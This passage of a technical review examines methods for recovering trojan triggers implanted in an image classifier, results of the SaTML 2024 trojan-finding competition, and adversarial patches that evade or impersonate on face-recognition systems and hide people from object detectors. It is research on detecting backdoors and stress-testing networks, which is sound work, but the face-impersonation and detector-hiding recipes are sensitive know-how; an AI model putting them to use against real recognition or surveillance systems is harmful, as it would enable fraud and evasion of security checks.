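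Only one of 100 people recognized the fork in RFLA-Gen's images. If the images had been meaningless and people had guessed at random, about 12 would have been right. The images must therefore have led most people to choose something else on the list, which included a car, a laptop and a tap.

Such an image may still reflect the network accurately. The ResNet50 could recognise ordinary cicadas after the fine-tuning, and it may have had other odd associations with "cicada" that nobody implanted. The optimiser can lower its loss by using any of these. A survey answer counts as right only if it names the implanted trigger, so a patch that revealed a different, real fault would count as a failure.

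Real investigators also have to describe what they see without a list of eight candidates, one of which is right, and then test their description, perhaps by pasting in a photograph. A survey with open answers would be more realistic, but someone would have to judge which answers were close enough.

### People and CLIP

Surveying 1,000 people is expensive, so Casper and colleagues tried to automate the test with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP compared each synthetic image with the eight options, and they converted the similarities to probabilities. For most methods, they averaged CLIP's confidence in the correct option over the ten images. For the inner neurons, they used only the image that CLIP classified most confidently, because each image showed a different neuron.

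Across the nine methods, CLIP's average confidence in the right answer ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, while people's average success rate ranged from 12% to 47%. The two measures differ somewhat, because a model can rank the right answer first with low confidence, but even CLIP's best average was low.

People recognised the sandwich in the images from three methods and mostly missed it in the rest. CLIP gave "sandwich" a confidence above 0.6 for five methods, including at least two where most people missed it. CLIP may have detected something they didn't, or it may have tended to score "sandwich" above "omelette" and "nachos" regardless of the image. Using an automatic evaluator like this to improve a patch method could be misleading, because the method would be tuned to raise the evaluator's scores even if people still couldn't recognise the target.

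### Readable images and unusual faults

A generator's prior helps people read a patch, but it also affects which faults the search will find. A simple model makes the trade-off clearer. Let $\pi(p)$ be how plausible an image $p$ is under the prior, and suppose that a method minimises

$$J(p) - \beta \log \pi(p),$$

where $\beta$ sets the prior's strength. Now compare a familiar-looking patch $a$ with an unusual one $b$ that fools the network better. The search prefers $b$ only if

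$$J(a) - J(b) \;>\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}.$$

If the prior makes $a$ 1,000 times as plausible as $b$ and $\beta$ is 0.1, the right-hand side is about 0.69. If $J$ is the average negative log-probability of the target class, the unusual patch $b$ has to make the target about twice as probable before the search will choose it. A stronger prior would require a larger advantage. A fixed generator can restrict the search more than this model does, because no advantage is large enough to select a pattern that the generator can't produce.

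The survey shows some signs of this. The smiley emoji and the green star are flat graphic shapes. With the visualisations built from smooth shapes, 97% of people identified the smiley and 73% identified the star, more than with either RFLA method. Only 4% identified the doughnut and 25% the sandwich, compared with 61% and 99% with RFLA-Perturb. BigGAN, the generator in the original RFLA-Perturb, was trained on photographs of ImageNet classes that include bagels and cheeseburgers, which resemble the doughnut and sandwich. The pattern doesn't always hold, since only 10% of people identified the strawberry from RFLA-Perturb's images even though ImageNet has a strawberry class.

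Every method failed on the style trojans, possibly because none had a prior suited to them. RFLA-Perturb and RFLA-Gen produce a patch, which can show a sample of wood grain but can't redraw a whole ladle in that texture. TABOR's search covered the whole image for these trojans, but its prior was too weak to produce anything recognisable.

The effect of changing the generator's weights on the prior is less certain. Fine-tuning can let the generator produce images that the original couldn't, which would widen the range of faults it can find. The generator can also collapse to a single pattern, which would narrow that range. Casper and colleagues observed that the two RFLA methods produced visibly different images. This fits the methods' different results but doesn't show which one covers a wider range of faults.

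The benchmark can't measure what methods with strong priors miss, because Casper and colleagues chose triggers that the general public would easily recognise. This makes sense for tools meant to help people, but it favours methods that produce recognisable images. Some of the features a network uses may not be recognisable to people. In an interview with the podcast host Filan (2023), Casper described a 2019 experiment that supports this. The experimenters added faint perturbations to images so that a classifier would assign them a new class, then relabelled them with that class. Nearly all the new labels looked wrong to people. A network trained on these images still learned to classify unaltered ones, so the perturbations must have contained information that also holds for real photographs.

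Casper told Filan that people might not be able to pick up on everything useful that a network can, and that an approach centred on human understanding may involve unavoidable trade-offs. A generator that suppresses faint patterns makes its patches easier to interpret partly by leaving out features that people can't pick up on. If someone finds nothing strange in 100 such patches, the search has found no fault that people can interpret, but the network could still have other faults. Pixel optimisation is therefore a useful complement, even when nobody can name what its patches show. If a pixel patch fools the network far more reliably than any patch from a generator, the network is probably responding to something the generator can't produce.

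### Are trojans too easy?

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that trojans could be much easier to find than the faults that arise in normal training, because trojans are unusually strong. If so, even the scores of 47% and 42% may overstate how well the methods would find those faults.

Within the benchmark, however, stronger trojans were not easier to identify. The style trojans worked on at least 82% of images, but people almost never identified them. The natural-feature trojans worked on fewer than 43% of images, yet both RFLA methods had their best results on them. A method's ability to draw the trigger seems to have mattered more than how firmly the network had learned it. The comparison is imperfect because the natural features also had different answer options, and a patch showing a large, clear sandwich may activate the trojan more reliably than the sandwiches in ordinary photographs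 do.

The methods also had the target class for every trojan, and the synthetic patch methods had the source class for the four restricted ones. An investigator with an unfamiliar network would have to search 1,000 possible target classes, or 999,000 ordered pairs of classes if the fault depends on the source. At 6,400 steps per target, running RFLA-Perturb on every class would take 6.4 million steps, and running it on every pair would take about 6.4 billion. Fine-tuning a new generator for each target has the same problem, so a full search needs either far fewer patches per target or a generator that covers many targets at once.

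## A revised fine-tuned generator in the 2024 trojan-finding competition

Poor settings may have lowered RFLA-Gen's score in the trojan survey, where it averaged 42%. In September 2023 the benchmark's creators opened a competition on the same trojaned ResNet50 as part of SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. A team from the South Korean university UNIST won with RFLA-Gen2, a revised version of RFLA-Gen. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) describe the winning method and the competing ones in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*.

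### Two tasks

According to *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, each entrant submitted ten machine-generated images or captions for each of the 12 trojans, along with the code. The organisers then surveyed 100 people, as before. To set a record, an entry had to beat 49%, the average in the earlier survey for images from all nine previous methods together. The prize was $4,000.

The benchmark's 12 triggers were already public, so entrants could adjust a method until its images for "cicada" looked like the trigger, a fork. A high survey score could therefore partly reflect tuning to the known triggers.

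In the other task, entrants had to guess the triggers that the organisers had kept secret for four more natural-feature trojans in the network. They knew the target classes and could use any method, but had only one guess per trigger. They had no list of eight options to choose from, so a correct guess is unlikely to be luck.

Five entries made guesses. One used SNAFUE, and the other four used new methods.

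| Target class | Secret trigger | Trojan's success rate | RFLA-Gen2 | TextCAVs | FEUD | Prototype Generation | SNAFUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn mower | Spoon | 24.2% | Wooden spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon |
| Drum | Carrot | 32.2% | Carrot | Carrot | Basket | Carrot | Barrel |
| Coho salmon | Chair | 17.6% | Chair | Chair | Chair | Chair | White dog |
| Punching bag | Potted plant | 40.0% | Flowerpot | Potted plant | Potted plant | Christmas tree | Boxing gloves |

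The organisers accepted "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot" as correct answers, so RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs each found all four triggers. The weaker trojans weren't harder to find. Four entries identified the chair, which had the lowest success rate, and only three identified the potted plant, which had the highest.

Several wrong guesses have an obvious connection to the target class. Baskets and barrels are shaped like drums, and boxing gloves go with punching bags. Here the search probably found something that any ImageNet classifier would associate with the target. To find a trojan, a method has to separate the implanted association from the ordinary ones.

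### How RFLA-Gen2 works

The procedure has four steps:

1. As in RFLA-Gen, the team fine-tunes a generator, here BigGAN, to make patches that lead the trojaned ResNet50 to choose the target class.
2. The loss also penalises patches that resemble the target class.
3. After training, the team scores each patch by the network's confidence in the target class when the patch is present. For natural-feature trojans, the team also compares the patch with the classes that the trojaned network tends to confuse with the target.
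4. The team repeats the training and keeps the best patches from all the runs.

The penalty in step 2 has the same purpose as the term that excludes the target class in RFLA-Perturb, but it is harder to get right on a trojaned network. Suppose a patch clearly shows a spoon. The trojaned network might label it "lawn mower" because of the trojan. If the penalty used that network to measure resemblance, it would push the generator away from the correct answer. A clean network would not have been trained to link spoons with lawn mowers, so it would measure resemblance more reliably. The competition report doesn't specify which network the team used for the penalty.

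The team did use a clean network to study confusions between classes. The organisers had implanted the spoon trojan by relabelling photographs that contained spoons. ImageNet has no general "spoon" class, but it does have "wooden spoon", and the trojaned network may have become more likely to classify photographs from that class as lawn mowers. The report describes this comparison only in words. One way to write it is

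$$d_k = \mathbb{E}_{x \in k}\big[f_y(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x \in k}\big[f^0_y(x)\big],$$

where $f_y$ is the trojaned network's probability for the target class $y$, $f^0_y$ is the clean network's, and the average covers photographs of class $k$.

In a made-up example, the trojaned network gives "lawn mower" an average probability of 0.05 on photographs of wooden spoons and 0.08 on photographs of tractors. The clean network's averages are 0.001 and 0.08, so the differences are 0.049 for wooden spoons and zero for tractors, even though tractors have the higher average in the trojaned network. A patch that the trojaned network classifies as a wooden spoon is then a good candidate for the trigger, while one it classifies as a tractor probably just resembles a lawn mower.

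"Wooden spoon" and "flowerpot" are both ImageNet class names, which suggests that the team relied on the network's labels for at least some of its guesses. If so, ranking the classes by $d_k$ might have revealed these two triggers without any generator. ImageNet has no carrot class, so the generated images presumably mattered more for that trigger.

### The same clean network, without images

TextCAVs (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024), the other method that found all four triggers, starts from a word or phrase and estimates how strongly the target network associates it with a class, without synthesising images.

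To do this, they have to translate text into the target network's features. CLIP represents text and images as vectors in one shared space. Nicolson and colleagues run a set of images through both CLIP and the target network, then train a linear layer $h$ to predict the target network's features from CLIP's. They also train a layer that maps in the opposite direction, and penalise vectors that change on a round trip between the two networks. This lets them use text in training, even though the target network can't process text.

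The vector for a concept $c$ is then

$$v_c = h(\Psi(c)),$$

where $\Psi(c)$ is CLIP's vector for the text. If $s_k$ is the target network's score for class $k$, its sensitivity to the concept is

$$S_{c,k} = \nabla s_k \cdot v_c.$$

This measures how fast the class score rises as the features move towards the concept. Nicolson and colleagues use the features just before the final layer, where $\nabla s_k$ is the list of weights for class $k$. Once $h$ is ready, testing a new concept therefore requires no photographs and almost no computation.

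For an ordinary ResNet50, the concepts with the highest sensitivity for "bullfrog" include "green frog" and "western toad". Similar concepts would also rank highly for a trojaned network. The competition entry therefore ranked concepts by the difference between the trojaned network's sensitivity and that of the original pretrained network. Both networks should be about equally sensitive to frogs, so frogs should drop down the list, while a concept connected to the trigger should rise.

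A language model supplied the concepts by listing words similar to each ImageNet class. The automatic ranking can't find a trigger that is missing from this list, but a person can add words and test them immediately. This may be why TextCAVs did better on the secret triggers than in the survey, where it came third. Survey participants saw a fixed list of five concepts and couldn't test their own ideas.

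Nicolson and colleagues also tested the method on a more realistic fault. They trained a network on chest X-rays after removing every patient who had a collapsed lung but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. For the collapsed-lung class, 44 of this network's 50 highest-ranked sentences referred to support devices, compared with 13 for a network trained on the full data. Only two of the first network's 50 sentences related to the disease itself, which would look suspicious even without a comparison network.

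Both entries that found all four secret triggers used a clean reference network. SNAFUE doesn't use one, and neither do FEUD and Prototype Generation as their makers describe them. Five entries and four triggers are too few to establish that the reference caused the difference, but the explanation is plausible. A clean network also associates barrels with drums, so comparing the two networks would have made "barrel" a less attractive guess.

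The original network was available because the organisers had made the trojaned one by fine-tuning a public ResNet50. Someone who buys a network trained from scratch may have nothing to compare it with. A clean reference is also more useful for finding tampering than for finding faults that commonly arise in ordinary training, because both networks can share those faults. If both have learned to associate cows with grass, for example, subtracting one network's sensitivity from the other's will hide the fault.

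### FEUD

Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion (FEUD), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, came second in the survey task. It builds one patch at a time and then uses generative models to make the patch easier to recognise.

FEUD begins by optimising pixels. The code released by Moore and Shriver adjusts the 12,288 values in a patch of 64 by 64 pixels to raise the probability of the target class. Additional loss terms smooth the patch, increase its contrast and penalise similarity to five typical images of the target class. A captioning tool built on CLIP then describes the patch. Finally, a diffusion model uses the patch and its caption to redraw the patch as a more natural image.

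The table shortens FEUD's captions and gives the percentage of people who picked the right trigger. These scores come from *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme. The last column repeats the 2023 results for ordinary pixel patches.

| Trigger | Target class | FEUD's caption, shortened | FEUD | Pixel patches |
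|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Bullfrog | Yellow object with a face | 82 | 26 |
| Clownfish | Albatross | Clownfish in water | 92 | 54 |
| Green star | Orangutan | Green star-shaped object | 45 | 63 |
| Strawberry | Goose | Bitten piece of fruit | 17 | 49 |
| Jaguar style | Vizsla | Dog in grass with a toy | 13 | 22 |
| Elephant skin style | Ice cream | Plate of food with bananas | 5 | 3 |
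| Jellybeans style | Ruler | Dog in a basket with a cake | 27 | 33 |
| Wood grain style | Capuchin | Birds on a tree branch | 5 | 14 |
| Fork | Cicada | Fork on a plate | 85 | 90 |
| Apple | Bucket | Hands holding a blue and green object | 3 | 1 |
| Sandwich | Cellphone | Hamburger with lettuce and tomato | 88 | 3 |
| Doughnut | Spoonbill | Three doughnuts in a bag | 76 | 6 |
| **Mean** | | | **45** | **30** |

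FEUD, which was designed mainly for patches, averaged 59% on patch trojans, 63% on natural features and 12.5% on styles. The style score is the same as random guessing. Some of the style captions seem to describe the target class instead of the trigger. For example, a vizsla is a dog, and capuchin monkeys live among tree branches. The penalty for resembling the target class evidently doesn't remove everything normally associated with it.

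Redrawing alone can't explain the large gains on the sandwich and the doughnut, because the captioning tool recognised both foods before the diffusion model had changed the patches. People had recognised almost nothing in the 2023 pixel patches, so either FEUD's additional penalties produced clearer patches, or CLIP recognised something that people would have missed.

### Can redrawing add things the network never used?

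It can, because the target network plays no part in the last two stages. If $p$ is the optimised patch, the final image is

$$r = R\big(p,\, c(p)\big),$$

where $c$ writes the caption and $R$ redraws the patch. The optimisation made $J(p)$ low, so $p$ fools the target network, but nothing in this formula keeps $J(r)$ low. The captioning tool may misread a smear of colour, and the diffusion model may then turn its mistake into a convincing object.

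The doughnut caption mentions a bag and the fork caption mentions a plate, but the organisers implanted neither as a trigger. The network could still respond to them, since photographs of forks often contain plates, but a picture of a fork on a plate doesn't show which object matters. This does little harm in the survey if people recognise the fork, but an investigator who doesn't know the trigger could waste time on the plate.

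Redrawing may also lose information. Only 17% of people identified the strawberry from FEUD's images, compared with 49% for the earlier pixel patches. A caption that mentions fruit without naming a strawberry could have led the diffusion model to draw something else. The patches also differed, though, so the gap may not be due to redrawing. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues more generally that methods relying on text prompts inevitably lose information when they convert an image to a prompt.

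An investigator could test FEUD's images by pasting $p$ and $r$ into the same photographs and comparing the target's probability with each. If $r$ has little effect, the redrawing has removed something important. If $r$ still works, covering the plate and then the fork would show which one the network responds to.

Newer diffusion-based methods keep the target network involved for longer. *DEXTER* (2025) feeds a learned prompt to a fixed Stable Diffusion model, passes the image to a classifier, and uses the gradient of a chosen activation to improve the prompt. As in RFLA-Perturb, the generator's weights don't change, but the output is a whole image instead of a patch. The diffusion model can still add a plate to an image of a fork, because the objective scores the whole image and doesn't require every object in it to be useful.

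*Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) measures such details more directly. It uses a diffusion model to make meaningful edits to an image, such as changing one attribute of a face, and ranks the edits by their effect on the classifier's scores. This shows which changes influence the classifier, but only among the proposed edits.

### A weak prior

Prototype Generation takes the opposite approach to FEUD. Tagade and Rumbelow optimise the pixels of a whole image to activate the target class, which produces a kind of class impression. To suppress noise, they use only light smoothing and random transformations such as shifts and rotations. They avoided a strong prior because it could add sensible-looking details that don't reflect what the network has learned.

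Their method also rewards variety among the images for a class, in the hope that at least one will show the trojan. At first, the images tended to show the strongest ordinary features of the class instead of the trigger. Tagade and Rumbelow partly fixed this by replacing the usual objective, which maximises the class score, with one that uses cosine similarity. They suspect that finding trojans reliably would take larger batches and careful adjustment of the reward for variety.

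Prototype Generation came last of the four in the survey but found three secret triggers. Its wrong guess, a Christmas tree, was close to the correct answer, a potted plant. The people who made the images may have been better at interpreting them than the survey participants were. Casper and colleagues suggest that the method's weak prior could help with uncommon features, which this benchmark doesn't test.

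### What the record shows about fine-tuning

FEUD came second with 45%, so RFLA-Gen2 was the only entry to beat 49%. Neither the text of the competition report nor UNIST's announcement gives the winning average. If RFLA-Gen2 did no better than guessing on the four style trojans, its average was at most about 71%, even with perfect scores on the other eight.

The competition results show that a fine-tuned generator can produce useful images, and the four secret triggers show that this success didn't come only from tuning to known answers. The results don't show that changing weights works better than changing latents, because RFLA-Gen2 also used the clean network and chose among several training runs. UNIST also attributes the win partly to carefully adjusting the settings.

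Choosing among runs could make a large difference by itself. Suppose that one run has a 40% chance of producing a recognisable trigger, and that the selection step always picks a successful run if there is one. With four runs, the chance rises to

$$1 - 0.6^4 \approx 0.87.$$

The same selection might help RFLA-Perturb at least as much, because its patches come from separate searches. If the clean network mainly helps people pick the right patches, it could work with patches from any source.

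A fair comparison would give both methods the same generator, penalties and computing time, and test each with and without the clean network. It would also need several runs of each, with the selection rule fixed before anyone saw the triggers. The competition aimed instead to find methods that work, and entrants were free to change everything at once.

Casper and colleagues report that no method, including RFLA-Gen2, matched or beat any other on every trojan, and they still recommend using several together. They also conclude that people can now identify all the patch and natural-feature triggers with the help of at least some methods, but still can't identify the style triggers.

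### Work since the competition

The winning team next turned to the style triggers. *Style Trigger Visualization via GAN and Style Transfer Networks for Robust AI* (Yun, Jung and colleagues, 2024) combines a GAN with networks that transfer the style of one image to another. This is a sensible choice for triggers that a patch can't fully show.

Most later work on trojans has had other aims. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025), investigators received two small image classifiers and had to identify which one contained a trojan. A red triangle in the corner of an image caused the trojaned classifier to label the image "truck". The investigators compared how the two networks responded to a simple whole-image attack and identified the trojaned one in 82% of cases. When a hint led them to examine only trucks, they identified it in every case. But the attack never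 reconstructed the triangle, so access to a clean network can reveal that something is wrong without showing what the trigger looks like.

Reese and colleagues found that trigger inversion, which works backwards from a network to an input that activates its trojan, was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds. It also required a lot of computation. Detectors repeatedly raised false alarms on clean networks that had learned accidental shortcuts. Finding these shortcuts could still be useful to someone looking for any fault, not only deliberate tampering.

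*InverTune* (2025) reconstructs triggers in models like CLIP by optimising directly in the space that text and images share, usually for a few hundred steps. The reconstructed trigger then helps to locate and repair the affected parts of the model. It has to activate the trojan, but a person doesn't have to recognise it.

Competitions have also moved to other kinds of network. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a contest, organised with the European Space Agency, to recover triggers from models that forecast time series. VIPL (2025), a Chinese research group, won a contest to recover triggers from language models. By 2026 the UNIST laboratory had entered a challenge on reducing the effect of triggers in language models.

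Nobody appears to have repeated the survey of RFLA-Perturb and RFLA-Gen on a newer network, such as a vision transformer. Even the FEUD results that Reese and colleagues published in 2026 come from the ResNet50 used in the 2024 competition. Faster image synthesis could reduce the computation needed for a new comparison. In *Structured Visual Landscape*, Zhao and Wang (2026) edit the latents of a trained model to generate images that activate chosen parts of a network, without a separate optimisation for each image. Like RFLA-Gen, this method does most of its computation during training.

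## Pixel, fixed-generator and trained-generator patches for faces and objects

Work on face recognition and object detection comes closer to a controlled comparison of the constructions than the trojan experiments, which didn't isolate the construction's effect. Xiao and colleagues used the same loss for all their face patches, and Pavlitskaya and colleagues attacked one object detector with pixel, fixed-generator and trained-generator patches. Both groups measured how well the patches fool networks, not what people can learn from them.

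### A loss on face embeddings

The loss for the face patches uses the distance between two photographs' embeddings, which the face-recognition network scales to length one. If $f(x_s)$ and $f(x_t)$ are the embeddings, the distance is

$$D_f(x_s, x_t) = \|f(x_s) - f(x_t)\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos\big(f(x_s), f(x_t)\big).$$

The system accepts two photographs as the same person when their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. To dodge recognition, an attacker wears a patch that increases the distance to another photograph of the attacker. To impersonate someone, the attacker wears a patch that reduces the distance to a photograph of that person. Neither loss uses a class label, so both work for people who weren't in the network's training data.

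Xiao and colleagues assumed that the attacker can neither inspect the target network nor query it, and so must use a surrogate. The patch could change only the pixels in a region shaped like an eyeglass frame or, in other tests, a respirator. They used ArcFace, CosFace and FaceNet in turn as the surrogate, and targeted the other two networks and two commercial services, Face++ and Aliyun.

### Why pixel patches transferred poorly

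The main pixel method started from the attacker's own face and took 400 gradient steps with random transformations. With ArcFace as the surrogate, its impersonation patches fooled ArcFace every time, but fooled CosFace in only 37% of cases and FaceNet in 27%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting: the patches depend on details of the surrogate that other networks don't share.

When the patch started from the target person's face instead of the attacker's, success rose to 50% on CosFace and 34% on FaceNet. They infer that the original search had stopped at a poor solution. Part of the gain may have a simpler explanation. The method kept each pixel within 40 levels of its starting value, on a scale of 0 to 255, so a patch that began as the target's eyes still looked like them at the end.

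Xiao and colleagues provide stronger evidence by varying that limit. A looser limit gives the optimiser more patches to choose from, which should help if the surrogate is a good guide to the target. Success on the other networks rose until the limit reached about 40 levels and then fell, which is what overfitting would produce.

### Searching a face generator

The alternative takes the patch from StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on photographs of faces, with its weights fixed. If $h(s)$ is the face that the generator computes from latents $s$, the attacker's photograph becomes

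$$x' = x_s \odot (1 - M) + h(s) \odot M,$$

where $M$ is one inside the eyeglass frame and zero elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The optimiser adjusts $s$ for 100 steps from a random start. The result looks like glasses with someone else's eyes and brows printed on them.

The table gives success rates in per cent for eyeglass patches with ArcFace as the surrogate, on 400 pairs of photographs for each goal.

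| Goal and method | ArcFace (surrogate) | CosFace | FaceNet | Face++ | Aliyun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging, pixels | 100 | 30 | 71 | 16 | 74 |
| Dodging, latents | 100 | 61 | 94 | 80 | 99 |
| Impersonation, target's face pasted in | 47 | 37 | 30 | 24 | 9 |
| Impersonation, pixels from attacker's face | 100 | 37 | 27 | 19 | 7 |
| Impersonation, pixels from target's face | 100 | 50 | 34 | 25 | 8 |
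| Impersonation, latents | 100 | 58 | 46 | 34 | 17 |

The surrogate column barely helps in choosing a method, because every optimised patch works on the surrogate. On the other four networks, the latent patches did best in every comparison, and their lead was largest in dodging. Pasting in the same region of the target's face worked about as well as the ordinary pixel patch, so the pixel optimisation added very little that transferred. The latent patches beat the pasted region on every network, which means they did more than copy the target's eyes.

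The advantage of latent patches depends on the surrogate. With FaceNet as the surrogate and the same photographs, pixel patches that started from the target's face had higher success rates than latent patches (30% versus 27.5% on ArcFace and 33% versus 24.5% on CosFace).

The different optimisers and starting points may also have mattered. The difference in random transformations probably doesn't explain the result, since the latent method in the table didn't use them, and adding them reduced its dodging success on CosFace from 61% to 51%.

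### Is it the latents or the faces?

A generator might help merely because it has fewer numbers to adjust, or because it produces faces. Xiao and colleagues separated these explanations by keeping StyleGAN2's architecture and changing its weights. These are the success rates for impersonation, in per cent, again with ArcFace as the surrogate:

| StyleGAN2's weights | ArcFace (surrogate) | CosFace | FaceNet |
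|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trained on cars | 98.5 | 9.5 | 10.8 |
| Trained on faces | 100 | 58.3 | 46.3 |

The car generator's patches fooled the surrogate almost every time but transferred far worse than pixel patches. Searching latents therefore doesn't prevent overfitting to the surrogate by itself. The prior also has to favour features that the surrogate and the target both use, which for two face-recognition networks are likely to be facial features. This is the cleanest result in the paper because the loss, architecture and search procedure stay the same.

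The prior can also restrict the patch too much. When the optimiser could adjust only StyleGAN2's input vector, it fooled even the surrogate in only 42% of cases. StyleGAN2 converts that vector into a second one that controls the style of each layer. Letting the optimiser adjust a separate copy of this second vector for each layer raised success to 100% on the surrogate and from 11% to 57.5% on CosFace.

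In a small printed test, one volunteer wore glasses made to impersonate three people, and Xiao and colleagues measured the similarity to each of them on two networks. The latent glasses gave a higher average similarity in five of the six cases. They report no success rates for this test, so it isn't clear how often the impersonation would have succeeded.

### The same method on ordinary classifiers

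An appendix repeats the comparison on ImageNet, using BigGAN and a cross-entropy loss. The largest patches covered 29% of the image. Pixel patches fooled the surrogate, a ResNet101, every time, but fooled three other classifiers in at most 1.2% of cases. Latent patches fooled the surrogate in 73.5% of cases and the others in 7% to 25%.

However, BigGAN received the target class as an input. An ordinary BigGAN picture of that class, with no optimisation, already succeeded in 4% to 9% of cases on the three other classifiers. Part of the transfer therefore comes from the patch looking like the target class, which the disguise penalties in RFLA-Perturb discourage.

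Results on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images in ten classes, support the same conclusion. For patches covering a quarter of the image, pixel optimisation succeeded in 23% to 40% of cases on networks other than the surrogate. Latent search without the target class as an input did no better, at 24% to 27%. Latent search with the class reached 78% to 85%, though the two searches also adjusted different sets of latents. The face generator, by comparison, did not take the target's identity as an input.

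*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes a related effect for attacks that change the whole image. Adjusting the latents of Stable Diffusion's image encoder instead of the pixels produced changes that were mostly smooth and coarse and transferred well to several kinds of classifier. A generator may therefore help transfer both by supplying relevant content and by suppressing fine patterns that suit only one network.

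### Two ways to use a generator against a detector

An object detector returns a set of boxes, each with a probability for each class and an objectness score, which is the detector's confidence that the box contains an object. The detector studies below all use losses that act on these outputs, so their results are evidence about how to construct a patch but can't show whether a feature-space loss would work better.

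Pavlitskaya and colleagues attacked the widely used detector YOLOv3 with a patch meant to hide every object in the picture, including those the patch doesn't cover. For the pixel version, they used the detector's training loss, with labels for an image that contains no objects.

The first generator method trains a GAN and the patch together. It uses DCGAN, a small GAN, and 1,385 photographs of single flowers. In each round, the GAN first trains on the flowers in the usual way, using fresh noise. Then the generator turns a separate noise vector, reserved for the patch, into an image. The code pastes this image into a photograph, runs the detector, and uses the loss to adjust the patch's noise vector.

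In this basic form the method failed. The patches were badly distorted and had no effect on the objects around them. It worked better when the detector's loss also updated the generator's weights, so that the generator pursued

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{GAN}}(\theta) + L_{\text{det}}\big(G_\theta(z_p)\big)$$

by alternating between the two terms, where $z_p$ is the patch's noise vector. The patches then looked like flowers and hid a few objects. But the two terms kept pulling the generator in different directions. The patch was a dandelion after 2,000 rounds and a daisy after 4,000. The detector's confidence in one object was 0.52 after 2,500 rounds and had climbed back to 0.68 by 5,000. A third schedule, with a single generator update after the others, hid more objects but never learned to draw flowers.

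The second method keeps the generator's weights fixed and adjusts only its latents, as RFLA-Perturb does. Pavlitskaya and colleagues tried it with a DCGAN pretrained on flowers and with BigGAN set to the "daisy" class. This avoids having two competing losses, but the patches darkened during optimisation, and the BigGAN patch was completely black after 7,000 rounds.

Randomly changing the patch's brightness, contrast and noise before pasting it solved this problem. The BigGAN patch still showed a daisy, on a background that resembled a field. The same changes slightly weakened the attack for DCGAN.

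### Detection scores

The table shows results for universal patches tested on 45 images. Average precision measures how completely and accurately a detector finds objects of one class. A perfect score is 100, so a lower score means a stronger attack. The mean covers all classes.

| Patch | Mean over classes | Person | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 80.3 | 7.9 |
| Black square | 4.2 | 55.2 | 3.1 |
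| Pixels | 3.4 | 28.4 | 0.0 |
| Fixed BigGAN, random brightness and contrast (two patches) | 4.4 and 4.1 | 39.3 and 32.0 | 0.4 and 0.3 |
| Fixed DCGAN, random brightness and contrast | 3.8 | 41.2 | 0.3 |
| DCGAN trained with the patch | 3.9 | 46.0 | 0.3 |

A plain black square lowers the mean from 43.8 to 4.2, so most of the drop does not depend on the patch's pattern, and a low mean is not enough to show that a method works. Differences of a few tenths also mean little with only 45 images. The black square result may also explain why the generator patches kept darkening, since black was already an effective attack.

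In the "person" column, which is more useful, the pixel patch lowered the score by 26.8 points more than the black square did. The better BigGAN patch achieved 87% of that extra reduction, the other BigGAN patch 59%, the fixed DCGAN 52% and the jointly trained one 34%. The gap between the two BigGAN patches is larger than the gap between the better one and the pixel patch, so a single run of each method does not rank them reliably.

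Pavlitskaya and colleagues set the patch size to each generator's natural output, 128 pixels square for BigGAN and 64 for DCGAN, so the BigGAN patches had four times the area, which further complicates the comparison. The two DCGAN rows are the fairest pair, and in them the fixed generator did better than joint training by about five points.

The researchers judged BigGAN's patches the most natural-looking. The universal patch from the fixed DCGAN, a smaller generator, was no longer recognisable as a flower, yet it hid people less well than the better BigGAN patch. Joint training might work better with a larger GAN, but the researchers did not try it with BigGAN because training that network takes so much computation.

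Pixel patches also needed careful tuning. In tests on a single photograph, a patch 80 pixels square hid every object after 5,000 rounds at a high learning rate, but failed after 15,000 rounds at either of two lower rates.

### Latent search without gradients

The methods above all need gradients from the target network or a surrogate. The evolutionary search in *Patch of Invisibility* needs only the detector's outputs. If $L_i$ is the loss of the patch from $z + \sigma\epsilon_i$, where $z$ is BigGAN's current latent vector and $\epsilon_i$ is one of $n$ random vectors, the estimated gradient is

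$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i\, \epsilon_i.$$

Directions that happened to raise the loss get a large weight, and the next step moves away from them.

The number of adjustable values, $d$, determines how good this estimate is. Suppose that the loss is roughly linear near the current point and that the code subtracts the average loss first. Then the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is about

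$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{n + d + 1}}.$$

BigGAN's input vector has 120 entries here, and the largest population was 110, which gives a similarity of about 0.69. A 128×128 colour patch, which has the same resolution, has 49,152 values, so the same number of trials gives a similarity of only about 0.05, and a pixel search moves almost at random.

The experimental results fit this calculation. Each gradient-free search was limited to 110,000 queries. The scores below are the average precision for "person" with each method's best setting.

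| Method | Tiny-YOLOv3 | Tiny-YOLOv4 | YOLOv5s | SSD | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 72.4 | 95.4 |
| Estimated gradient, pixels | 77.7 | 77.9 | 71.8 | 67.2 | 87.7 |
| Estimated gradient, latents | 23.2 | 16.3 | 28.6 | 37.2 | 57.3 |
| Sparse changes to pixel squares | 41.6 | 47.1 | 63.0 | 64.0 | 82.2 |
| True gradient, pixels | 8.4 | 11.3 | 25.6 | 43.7 | 85.9 |
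| True gradient, latents | 16.9 | 14.5 | 36.1 | 35.9 | 86.6 |

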